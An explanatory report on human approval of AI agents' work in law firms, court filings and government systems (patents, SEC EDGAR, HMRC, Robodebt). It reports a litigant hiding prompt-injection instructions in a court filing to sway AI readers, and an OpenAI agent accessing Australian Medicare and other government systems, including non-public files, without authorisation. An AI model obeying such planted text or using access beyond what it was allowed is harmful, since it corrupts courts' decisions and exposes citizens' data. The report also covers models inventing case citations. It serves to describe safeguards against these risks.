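| Step | The agent may | A person must |
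|---|---|---|
| Value the claim | List medical bills and lost pay, with a link to the source of each figure | Check the figures and judge the chances at trial |
| Receive the first offer | Record the deadline and draft an explanation | Tell the client about the offer |
| Make a counteroffer | Draft it | Get the client's approval, then send it |
| Accept the second offer | Draft the acceptance and the agreement | Confirm the client's decision, then send the acceptance |
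| Receive the money | Match the deposit to the client's file | Confirm with the bank that it has cleared |
| Divide the money | Draft a statement of who receives what | Confirm the hospital's final figure and get the client's approval |
| Pay | Fill in the payment requests | Enter each transfer, then have a lawyer authorise it |
| Reconcile | Flag differences between the records | Investigate them and correct the accounts |

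Suppose a client accepts a $40,000 settlement offer by text message. Anyone who has taken over the client's phone number could send the same text. In *Hook, Line, and Stinker*, a set of training materials for lawyers, Teicher (2026) advises confirming such an instruction through a second channel. So the lawyer should call the client before sending the acceptance, even if the agent has matched the text to the right file.

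When the insurer's cheque arrives, the ledger may show $40,000 before the bank has collected the money. If the firm pays the client $20,000 that day and the cheque bounces, the firm will have used $20,000 of other clients' money. The policy check should therefore hold all payments on the claim until the bank confirms that the cheque has cleared.

The hospital might also reduce its claim to $5,400 at the last minute, which would raise the client's share to $21,000. Under Manitoba's guideline, the lawyer could not change the amount on a transfer waiting for approval. Someone would have to cancel it and enter a new one, so that two people check the new figure.

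The most dangerous message may be an email that appears to come from the client and gives a new bank account on the morning of the payment. An agent can flag the change, but staff should confirm it by phone, as with a supplier's new bank details. The *Wiring funds checklist* (2024) from practicePRO, part of a Canadian insurer of lawyers, has staff record whom they contacted, check the payee and every account detail, and take anything suspicious to a lawyer. Manitoba's guideline also suggests that the firm send a small test payment, such as $10, and use the contact details already in the file to ask the client whether it arrived before sending the rest.

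If the money still goes to a fraudster, the Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador advises firms to notify the bank immediately and ask it to recover the funds. Firms also have to report a potential loss of client money to the law society or its insurance programme. An agent can have the transaction details ready within seconds, which may help the bank act before the fraudster moves the money.

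After the firm has paid the client, the hospital and itself, the balance in the cyclist's ledger should be zero. If $1,000 remains because someone used the hospital's old figure, the firm must find out who is owed the money. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada's *Model Trust Accounting Rule* (2018) requires lawyers to pay out trust money as soon as practicable once the related legal work is complete, so the firm cannot leave the $1,000 in the account.

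## Court filings

A law firm can replace client money it sends to the wrong account, but a wrong court filing is harder to correct, because a judge has received a statement in the lawyer's name, the other side may have to answer it, and the public can read it. The State Bar of California accepts that agents will help prepare court documents but tells lawyers not to let agents file anything on their own.

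### What one upload does

Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing counts as signed if it is made through a person's account with that person's authorisation and carries their name in the signature block. Rule 11 applies to a lawyer's signature even if the lawyer never opened the document. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or make a serious case for changing it, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to, and that the purpose is not to harass or delay.

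If an agent files without permission, the lawyer could argue that nobody authorised the filing and so nobody signed it, but this is unlikely to help much. The federal court in San Francisco holds lawyers responsible for anyone they allow to use their login, and a judge would want to know why the agent had it. Even if the argument succeeded, the court would have to strike the unsigned motion unless the lawyer promptly signed it, and the deadline for filing a new one might have passed by then.

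In the San Francisco case, the upload also starts the opponent's 14 days to answer the motion. A defendant usually has 21 days to respond after receiving a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and can lose by default if they do nothing. Electronic filings are generally due by midnight, so an agent may finish a brief at 11:40 p.m., when the responsible lawyer is asleep. A firm can remove the temptation to let the agent file it by setting an internal deadline of noon on the day before the court's deadline.

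Anyone with an account on PACER, the federal courts' public records service, can usually download a filed document. Filers must therefore remove all but the last four digits of social security and bank account numbers, and refer to children by their initials. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) describes research by the Federal Judicial Center, which found that most of the unredacted social security numbers in public filings were in exhibits and attachments. An agent that assembles 200 pages of exhibits could easily include a page that nobody has read.

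Draft amendments would require filers in civil cases to remove entire social security numbers and use pseudonyms for children. They would also clarify that the privacy rules cover exhibits. Ordinary software can search for nine-digit numbers, but it may miss one in a blurred scan and cannot detect that a description of a school and an accident identifies a particular child.

A lawyer who notices a mistake can withdraw the motion or file a correction. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. That grace period does not apply when the judge acts without a request. The original normally stays on the docket even after it is withdrawn or corrected, and the opponent may already have paid a lawyer to answer it.

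### California's limit on filing

The State Bar of California tells lawyers to ensure that no document goes to a court without a lawyer's review and approval. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make representations for them. The limit also covers messages that look routine, so an agent could not email a judge's clerk on its own to ask for a new hearing date.

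The guidance gives agents more freedom in drafting. Its examples of what agents can do include revising a pleading over several rounds and preparing answers to the other side's requests for information. A lawyer must supervise and review this work and periodically reassess the system. Systems with more autonomy must have stronger controls.

In a letter of 22 August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the bar to consider moving its 2023 advice on generative AI into the official comments on the state's ethics rules and adding guidance on agents. A working group watched live demonstrations of agents and then rewrote the advice. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the filing limit responds to the risks of invented material in court documents and of agents filing autonomously.

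The guidance explains duties that lawyers already have and is not a disciplinary rule. Official comments would carry more weight. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would change the comments on six rules. Under one draft comment, a lawyer's duty of honesty to the court would include checking that every cited authority exists and is not misstated or taken out of context. Another would require lawyers to review and verify any AI output they use for a client. Public comment closed on 4 May 2026. At that point the proposal left the text of the rules unchanged, and Mohebbi and Brewer noted that any rule changes would need the Supreme Court's approval.

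### Supervision of software that runs overnight

Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, objects that the proposed comments never mention agents, although the court had asked about them. A lawyer might tell an agent in the evening to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a reply. By morning the agent will have made hundreds of small choices. The lawyer may miss errors in the agent's earlier reasoning if required to verify only the final draft, but the agent saves no time if the lawyer has to retrace every step. Stephens adds that nobody has defined "adequate supervision" for software that works faster than people, or said who the supervising lawyer is while it runs overnight.

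Stephens has an interest in lighter rules, as an employee of Steno, which sells services and technology to lawyers. But there is a real gap in the guidance, which discusses agents but in a footnote gives "supervision" only its ordinary meaning, so a lawyer learns little from it about how many of an agent's choices to check.

The delay between the agent's work and a lawyer's review matters less for filing than for research. However long the agent runs, the reply brief has no effect until somebody uploads it, so a lawyer can review it the next morning. But the lawyer can't tell from a finished draft what the agent left out. If the agent found a binding decision against the client and dropped it, the brief would mislead the court even if every remaining citation were accurate. Lawyers have a duty to disclose such decisions. A practical middle course is for the agent to keep a list of the authorities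 it read and rejected, and for the lawyer to read that list along with the final draft and the cited decisions.

### Oregon and Alabama

Other state bars have also dealt with agents, though not always with filing.

| | California | Oregon | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Legal work in general, with a specific limit on court filings | Chatbots and agents that talk to potential clients | Legal work in general, with a section on agents |
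| Position on autonomous action | No autonomous filing or contact with a court | Lawyer approval would be prudent | A documented human check before any action on a client's matter |
| Continuing oversight | Controls that increase with the agent's autonomy | A lawyer or trained staff member reviews conversations promptly | Regular audits of the agent's logs |

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to sign up new clients. The agent might decide to send an engagement letter without asking the lawyer. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the letter could create duties to somebody the lawyer has never met. The opinion does not cover court filings, but the same reasoning applies to them because in both cases an outsider relies on a message the lawyer never saw.

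The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) goes further than California by applying its checkpoint before any action on a client's matter. Read literally, that includes adding a deadline to the firm's own calendar. The lawyer should also define in writing what the agent may do autonomously, so the bar presumably expects some tasks to proceed without approval each time. Requiring a lawyer to approve every calendar entry would risk approval fatigue.

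The two state bars also differ on what lawyers must supervise. Alabama compares AI to a non-lawyer assistant, such as a paralegal. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) interprets Oregon's opinion as requiring lawyers to supervise the company that provides the agent. An Oregon lawyer would therefore look closely at the vendor's references and security policies, while an Alabama lawyer would think first about reviewing the agent's work. A careful firm has to do both, and the lawyer is responsible for the result in either state.

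### Invented citations

A language model can produce a plausible citation, complete with parties, a volume number and a year, for a case that never existed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with such material. It had passed 700 decisions by the end of 2025 and has continued to grow. The total can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It also leaves out invented cases that no judge or opponent noticed.

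Even a very reliable agent will produce some bad briefs, because each brief contains many citations. If each of 30 citations has a 1% chance of being invented, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the brief is:

**1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰ ≈ 26%**

At one error in 1,000 citations, the chance falls to about 3%. A firm that files 200 such briefs a year would still file about six that cite an invented case, unless somebody checked them first.

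Software can do much of this checking by looking up every citation in a legal database and comparing each quotation with the original text. It is much less reliable at deciding whether a case supports the argument, so a lawyer has to read the case. The Alabama State Bar recommends verifying every citation in a database such as Westlaw or Lexis, then having a second lawyer or senior paralegal review the brief. It also reprints ten proposed "commandments" for legal agents, one of which forbids them to invent sources, but adds that built-in principles cannot replace a lawyer's oversight.

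Sanctions have become more severe. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had used ChatGPT to add citations, and the other two had put their names to the motions without checking them. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal and sanctioned the lawyer over "grossly deficient" briefs with false citations that the justices attributed to AI (Berg, 2026, *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs*). Such a dismissal also harms the client, who may not have known how the lawyer wrote the brief.

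In all three cases, people submitted the documents, so the cases are strong evidence that lawyers need to check AI drafts but weaker evidence about agents that file for themselves. An agent filing with a lawyer's login would remove the lawyer's last opportunity to catch errors, though the cases also show that lawyers don't always check before filing.

### Robo-signing

People signed court documents without reading them long before AI could write them. In 2010, a "robo-signing" scandal broke out in the US mortgage industry. To foreclose on a home in many states, a lender had to file an affidavit (a sworn written statement) setting out what the borrower owed. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute during ordinary working hours. He had sworn to personal knowledge of facts he had not checked.

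At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents, employees signed other people's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to a fraud involving more than a million documents and went to prison. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other foreclosure abuses.

Many of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, so a false affidavit did not always mean a wrongful foreclosure. But the courts had relied on the signature as proof that somebody had checked the affidavit, and in thousands of cases nobody had. California's rule could fail in the same way, because the filing software would still accept motions from a lawyer who approved one a minute.

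A firm can make it harder for lawyers to approve filings without reading them. The software could limit how many filings one lawyer may approve in a day, refuse an approval that comes 20 seconds after the lawyer opens a 30-page brief, and ask the lawyer to confirm each cited case separately. These measures slow mass approval and leave a record that a judge can examine, but they don't prove that the lawyer read anything, since a document can be open but unread.

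### Courts with more to read

AI also lets one person produce far more documents. On 18 November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing in his case without a lawyer. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that he had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them generated with AI. The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice." The clerk must now reject anything from him that lacks the signature of a Florida lawyer in good standing.

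His filings averaged about four a month, a rate a determined person could manage without a computer. An agent connected to an e-filing account could submit 70 documents in an afternoon, but each would still take as long to read. If the judge's staff and the opposing lawyer together spent two hours on each document, the total would be 140 hours. A daily filing limit in the e-filing system would slow an agent down without anyone having to decide whether AI wrote the documents.

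One extreme case is weak evidence of an overall trend, and this litigant's legal training makes him unusual among people who represent themselves. Federal courts record whether a party has a lawyer but not whether AI helped write a filing. A rise in the number of people suing without lawyers could be due to AI, higher legal fees, more evictions or a new law that gives people more grounds to sue. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar courts or types of case over several years and check a sample of the filings. More filings may also mean that people with good claims are bringing them for the first time.

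### Software on the court's side

Courts use AI to cope with the volume of filings. The Palm Beach County system, for example, sorts incoming documents. Sorting mistakes can affect a party's rights, even though the work seems clerical. If the software labels an emergency motion as a routine notice, the judge may not see it in time. If it puts a document in the wrong case, strangers may read it and the other side may never receive it. If it treats a sealed document as public, it could reveal a witness's address.

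Even a small error rate matters at Palm Beach's volume. If software misrouted 1% of 5 million documents, 50,000 would go to the wrong place. Clerks could check the 10% of documents with the lowest confidence scores. If those 500,000 documents contained 80% of the errors, clerks would correct 40,000 and 10,000 would remain. These rates are invented, but a court can measure its own by having clerks classify a random sample without seeing the software's answers. It should measure emergency motions and sealed documents separately, since mistakes do the most harm there.

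Rejecting a document needs stricter control than routing one. Under Rule 5, a federal clerk may not refuse a filing solely because its form is wrong. Software can flag a missing page number, but if it rejected the document on the last day for filing, the filer might lose the case over a formatting error. A court can safely let software accept and sort documents while leaving every refusal to a clerk and keeping the original time of receipt when somebody corrects a mistake.

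Filers can also try to manipulate software that reads for the court. In August 2026, a federal judge revoked a litigant's e-filing privileges for hiding instructions in a court document that were meant to persuade any AI system processing it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse". SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes the case as probably the first documented attempt of this kind against a US court, and the first sanction for one.

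Sanctions deter people who expect to be caught, but courts can also limit what a successful prompt injection could achieve. They can let software that summarises motions read them without giving it permission to enter orders or change the docket, which summarising does not require. A judge who reads the motion as well as the summary may notice when the two disagree.

### The stalled federal rules

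US federal courts have no national rule on AI in filings. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure reports that the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules removed proposals on AI "hallucinations" from its agenda in April 2026.

Draft Rule 707, the proposed rule on machine-generated evidence that another committee held back in May, concerns what a party may use at trial, not who may file a motion. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) reports that a few commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts already had the problem, especially in criminal cases. According to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, the committee was also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organising a symposium. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration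 by the Advisory Committee*, from the civil litigation advocacy group LCJ, gives the symposium's date as October 2026 and its first question as whether the evidence rules are necessary.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the judiciary's difficulties in writing AI rules to the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI. It describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

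There is a reasonable case for leaving the filing rules alone. Rule 11 already holds lawyers responsible for citing invented cases, whether a model, a clerk or the lawyer made them up. A rule about "AI" would also have to define the term, and almost every legal research service now includes some AI. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, has taken this view. Baker Botts (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June that the court did not plan any standing orders on AI but that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions.

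Without a national rule, however, other courts have written their own. Some require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, and others require a certificate that somebody has verified the text. The Alabama State Bar tells lawyers to check the local rules and standing orders before every filing. An agent can collect those orders, but a firm that works in 20 districts may need 20 different procedures. Rule 11 also applies mainly after a filing is made. Courts can use it to punish a lawyer whose agent filed a bad motion, but it doesn't require the firm to prevent the agent from using its login. A short national rule requiring a named person to approve each filing would cover that gap without defining AI.

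### People without lawyers

California's limit assumes that the filer has a lawyer, but many people in court don't have one. A tenant in Florida who receives an eviction suit over unpaid rent has five working days to answer it. An AI agent could explain the suit, find the right form and draft an answer the same evening. If the court accepted only documents signed by a lawyer, a tenant who couldn't afford one would lose the home without being heard.

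Losing access to e-filing is a lesser burden, but a tenant who has to file on paper must get to the courthouse during office hours or rely on the mail, while the landlord's lawyer can file online until midnight.

Some of the federal courts' own advisers want to widen access to electronic filing. In June 2026, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure unanimously approved draft rules for public comment that would generally let people without lawyers use the e-filing system in their own cases. A court could set reasonable conditions, but it could not exclude everyone without a lawyer unless it made reasonable exceptions or offered another electronic way to file and receive notices. Filers would also no longer have to send separate paper copies to people who already get the court's electronic notices. The civil committee's vote to publish its part of the package was also unanimous (Vance,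 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*).

These drafts would make it easier for an agent to file for someone without a lawyer, because that person would have a login to share. Under its power to set reasonable conditions, a court could require account holders to approve each document personally and forbid them to give their password to software. Rule 11 applies to people who represent themselves, so they already make the same promises as a lawyer when they sign. They are less able to check citations, though, so a court could run every filing through a free citation check and warn the filer of any problems before accepting it.

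Filing limits also protect people of modest means. The person facing 70 motions may be a former spouse or a small landlord who has to answer each one without a lawyer. This is a good argument for restricting individuals who abuse the system, as courts did long before AI, but not for restricting everyone who uses AI or has no lawyer.

The Florida order requires a lawyer's signature. Someone with no money may be unable to get one, and a lawyer may reasonably refuse to sign for a litigant with that history. A gentler order lets the person ask a judge for permission to file each new document. This takes more of the court's time because the judge has to read each request, but a good claim can still get through.

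### From draft to receipt

A firm that uses an agent to prepare motions must also decide who files them. California forbids AI systems to file autonomously. Ordinary software arguably complies with that rule if it uploads one approved document and does not determine what to send or when. It is safest for the lawyer to upload the document personally, which takes a few minutes. In either case, the agent should have no access to the court login.

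| Step | Agent or software | Lawyer | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Collects the court's current rules and the judge's orders, including any on AI | Confirms which ones apply | Copies with dates |
| Draft | Writes the motion and lists the authorities it used and rejected | Decides on the arguments | The draft and the list |
| Citations | Looks up every case and compares every quotation | Reads the cited decisions | Result for each citation |
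| Facts | Links each factual claim to a page of evidence | Checks the claims against the evidence | The links |
| Privacy | Searches the motion and exhibits for protected details | Looks through every exhibit | List of redactions |
| Final version | Calculates a hash of the complete filing | Reads the motion as the judge will see it | The hash |
| Approval | Shows the case number, type of filing and deadline | Approves this version for this case | Name, time and hash |
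| Filing | Blocks the upload if anything has changed since approval | Uploads the document or releases it for upload | Time of submission |
| Receipt | Matches the court's notice with the approved request | Opens the filed copy and corrects any error | The notice and docket number |

If the court's notice is missing, the upload may have failed, and the lawyer needs to know before midnight. The notice also lists everyone who was sent the document electronically. If the firm learns that the document did not reach one of them, for example because an email bounced, that delivery does not count, and the firm has to serve that person another way.

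The firm should also download the filed copy. Courts often print the case number and filing date at the top of each page, so the copy's hash may differ from the approved version's even when the filing is correct. Someone therefore has to open the copy and check that it is the right motion, in the right case, with every exhibit attached.

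## Government records and official filings

A judge normally hears the other side before deciding a motion, but many government offices act on a filing without a hearing, and sometimes without any human involvement. The US Patent and Trademark Office, for example, grants some electronic petitions as soon as they are submitted if they meet every requirement, according to its *Legal Framework for Patent Electronic System* (2025).

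A company or a citizen may use an agent to file something with a government office, and the office may use its own agent to grant a benefit or change a register. The office has to know which person is responsible for each filing. Anyone affected by the office's actions has to be told about them and be able to get mistakes corrected.

### Patent accounts and signatures

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) lets AI tools do nearly all of the preparation, including drafting an application, filling in forms and helping upload documents. Filers generally don't have to disclose that they used AI. But the person named in a signature must enter it personally, so neither a secretary nor an AI tool may type a lawyer's name, even on the lawyer's instructions. By signing, the lawyer makes promises modelled on Rule 11, including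 that they made a reasonable inquiry, and relying on an AI tool's accuracy does not count as one.

That requirement makes bulk filing time-consuming. An agent could easily collect 300 earlier patents and list them on the form used to tell the examiner about related inventions. But whoever signs the form certifies that they have reviewed every item. At ten minutes each, the review would take 50 hours, which gives the lawyer a good reason to shorten the list.

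Only people can hold an account. A lawyer may sponsor a human assistant but not an AI tool. The assistant gets a separate login and can upload documents the lawyer has signed. The 2025 rules forbid using another person's login, and the office can close an account without warning.

The rules are less clear about what an agent may do while a lawyer is logged in. In its 2024 guidance, the office expects some tools to upload documents and holds the user responsible if a tool goes beyond the user's authorised access. The 2025 rules allow only the registered person to use the login. A lawyer who signs in and watches a program attach 40 files probably complies with both, but one who leaves an agent signed in overnight probably does not. The office has reserved the right to add a test that tells people from bots. The 2024 guidance restates existing rules and has no legal force of its own. It was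 still in effect in February 2026, according to an update to Werner's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Issues Guidance on AI* (2024).

If an agent replies to an examiner but enters the wrong application number, the reply goes into the wrong file, even if the document shows the right number. The intended application may then count as abandoned because its file contains no reply. The applicant can refile the reply or petition to have it moved, but has no automatic right to a transfer. Ordinary software can prevent this by comparing the number entered with the one on the document.

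The USPTO's identity rules are strict largely because of fraud. In August 2025 the office terminated more than 52,000 fraudulent trademark applications from a single firm, according to the law firm Olshan's *Yes*. Trademark filers must now verify their identity, and paralegals need a verified lawyer as a sponsor, according to the USPTO's *Identity verification*. Verification gives the office a person to hold responsible and an account to close, though it does not stop anyone from filing thousands of applications.

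Legal bulk filing may be growing too. In Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase*, lawyers connect AI tools and mass filing with a two-year rise in the share of trademark applications for marks not yet in use. This is the lawyers' impression, and the rise may instead come from businesses planning more new products.

### Software tokens at the SEC

EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, publishes the reports of companies and large investors. The law firm Weil explains that under the old process, anyone with a filer's public identification number and its confirmation code could file in the filer's name. The SEC discontinued the old passwords on 19 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Updates EDGAR Manual for Smoother Company Filings*.

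Everyone who files on EDGAR now needs an individual login, and a company's account administrators decide who may file for it. The SEC's *Understand EDGAR Next Roles* sets a minimum of two administrators, or one for an individual or a company run by its sole owner. Any administrator or authorised user can still submit a report alone, so a company that wants a second approval has to add it before the report reaches EDGAR.

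Unlike the patent office, the SEC has built a separate channel for software. A program must present two tokens, one for the company and one for an individual user, according to API Evangelist's *SEC EDGAR Submission API API*. According to insightsoftware's *Generate API Tokens*, the company's token expires after a year and the user's after 30 days, and a person must log in to create new ones. A company that connects its own software must also name at least two technical administrators for SEC staff to contact. Each request gets a tracking identifier, according to the SEC's technical specification, and the company can copy it into its audit trail.

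Companies can already buy software that uses this channel. FundApps' *Using the Filing Manager for SEC Disclosures* describes a product that automatically submits several reports on investors' holdings. An AI agent with both tokens could do the same for up to 30 days without anyone logging in. Investors trade on these reports within seconds. If the agent reported a stake of 51% instead of 5.1%, a corrected report an hour later would not reverse those trades.

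People still have to authorise the users, renew the tokens and confirm once a year that everyone on the list should be there, as Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Edgar Next Follow-Up* (2026) describes. A separate SEC rule requires anyone whose typed signature appears in a report to sign an authentication document before or at the time of filing, and the company has to keep that document for five years. The tokens do not prove that anyone signed this document. The company should therefore keep the tokens out of the agent's reach, in software that checks for the signed document before filing, as a law firm should with its court login.

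### Quarterly tax figures and the annual declaration

Since April 2026, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has required sole traders and landlords with a gross income above £50,000 to keep digital records and send it a summary every quarter through compatible software. The taxpayer logs in to give the software permission, which expires after 18 months. After the end of the year, the taxpayer or an accountant must declare that the final figures are complete and correct.

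| System | Software may | A person must |
|---|---|---|
| US patents | Draft, fill in forms and help upload | Hold the account and enter the signature |
| EDGAR | Submit a report with two valid tokens | Authorise users, renew tokens and sign for the contents |
| British income tax | Send the quarterly figures | Give permission and make the annual declaration |

The British system suits agents fairly well, because a wrong quarterly summary does not determine anyone's tax bill and the taxpayer can correct it before the declaration. The SEC's tokens are better than a shared password because they identify the company and user the software is acting for and expire automatically. For filings that take effect immediately, though, an office should ask for both a token and a person's approval of each document.

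Since January 2026, organisations using Denmark's patent filing system have been able to assign drafting to one employee and signing to another, and the system logs who did what, according to the Danish Patent and Trademark Office's *New Functionality in Submission of Electronic Patent Application* (2025). An AI agent could help the drafter, but the second employee would still have to sign the application.

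### The Medicare portal breach

Rules about accounts do not restrain an agent that gets in without an account. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It used no private account or password, according to OpenAI's notice to the government, as summarised in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government revealed the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

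The government learned of the breach nearly three months later:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches the systems. |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing older training and evaluation runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. |
| 11 September | Somebody reads the email. |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. |
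| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. |

OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the breach. It was unaware of what its agent had done for about eight weeks, then spent almost four weeks investigating. OpenAI said it wanted to give a full account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The government said it would investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law.

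Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that released emails and texts revealed delays by the Australian government as well. Another 12 days passed between the email and the agency's first request for details, and staff checked the inbox only once a day. A company that finds its agent in someone else's system should call the security team the same day, even if it knows little. Agencies should publish a phone number that somebody answers at night.

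A legal deadline for reporting incidents would also help, if it covered the right ones. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* described possible powers to make outside organisations quickly report breaches involving government identifiers. An intrusion into a statistics portal might not qualify, because the portal may not contain any Medicare numbers.

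The case is weak evidence about agents that people use to file forms, because nobody had given this one a task at Services Australia. But it shows that an agency has to limit what each public-facing system can access, whether a person or an agent is using it. Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

iTnews reports that the agency's reportable breaches from malicious or criminal acts rose from seven in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25, mainly because impostors tricked customers into giving up their login details. This would become easier if citizens got used to giving those details to AI agents, so governments need a separate channel for agents, like the one MAS plans for banks.

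### The patent office's own agent

Government offices also use agents to process the filings they receive. In March 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) introduced Class ACT, an agent that sorts trademark applications into classes of goods and adds the codes people use to search for logos. According to the USPTO announcement, this work used to take about five months and now takes minutes. USPTO's *Head of the class* reports that the agent had analysed 250,000 applications by about July.

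Accounts differ on when a person checks the codes the agent gives logos. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) describes lawyers at the office reviewing them before they take effect. The office's own announcement mentions human review but adds that examiners and the public get the information almost instantly. The timing matters because a company may search the register before it prints a new logo on its packaging, and it could miss an earlier, similar logo if the agent gave that one the wrong code. The office describes the agent's accuracy as high without giving a figure. It could measure the accuracy with a blind sample, as a court can for its sorting software.

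Another of the office's AI programs searches for earlier inventions and sends applicants up to ten documents. The pilot has room for 3,200 applications, but by 16 April 2026 the office had received only 169 requests to join and accepted 76. One participating lawyer told IPWatchdog that seven of the ten documents "missed the mark by miles". Poor results do little direct harm, because applicants don't have to respond to them and an examiner still decides the application.

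### People who cannot go elsewhere

A government agency has less reason than a bank to find its own errors, because it does not lose income when it treats people badly. Customers can leave a bank that keeps making mistakes, but someone who depends on a disability benefit, or a homeowner whose title is in the land register, has only one agency to apply to. Rights to notice, reasons and appeal partly make up for this weaker incentive.

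They also work as technical controls, because the person affected often has information the agency's software lacks, such as the month they lost their job, and can act as an independent reviewer. That works only if the agency sends a notice the person receives, gives reasons specific enough to check, and offers an appeal to somebody with the power to change the record. A claimant can learn little from "You were overpaid $5,850" but can immediately see the mistake in "We assumed you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year."

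Timing is just as important. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, because someone without money for food cannot wait for a later correction. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed disability payments to stop before a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. The approval-threshold formula for payments uses much the same factors, but judges do not convert the person's loss into dollars.

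Errors in death records show why an agent should, where possible, give notice before it changes a record. The US Social Security Administration receives about 3 million reports of deaths a year and has said that less than a third of 1% are wrong, which could still mean close to 10,000 living people recorded as dead. Banks and other agencies copy the information, so a person wrongly listed as dead may lose a pension and access to a bank account in the same week. An agent that processes death reports could write to the person's last known address before it changes the record, though some payments would then go to people who have died.

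HM Land Registry, which covers England and Wales, offers free email alerts about certain activity on a property. An alert may give the owner time to object to a fraudulent sale, but it does not block the sale. If an AI agent processed applications within seconds, the owner would lose that time unless the registry kept a waiting period.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people despite having notices and appeals. It used fixed rules rather than an AI agent.

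It began with a data match. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while they were on benefits. The tax office's figures often covered a whole year, but the size of a benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. The software filled the gap with an average:

**Assumed fortnightly income = yearly income ÷ 26**

The average is right only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly received A$600 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The worker earned A$26,000 that year, so the software counted A$1,000 in earnings for every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the worker would seem to have been overpaid by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights,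 that adds up to a debt of A$5,850, although the worker owed nothing.

The automated system then sent the person a letter asking them to check the figures online. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. The system sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the payslips, some of which were several years old. Some letters went to old addresses. If a person did not reply or could not produce the evidence, the software applied the average and the agency demanded repayment. The agency added a 10% fee in many cases, took money from tax refunds and passed some debts to private collectors.

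In 2017, members of an administrative tribunal began to overturn debts that relied on averaging. The agency did not appeal these decisions to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public, and kept using the method for everyone else. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the proposal would need a change in the law.

The scheme collapsed after Deanna Amato, a former student, sued over a debt of A$2,754. The agency obtained her actual pay records and found she had been overpaid by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it began to repay people.

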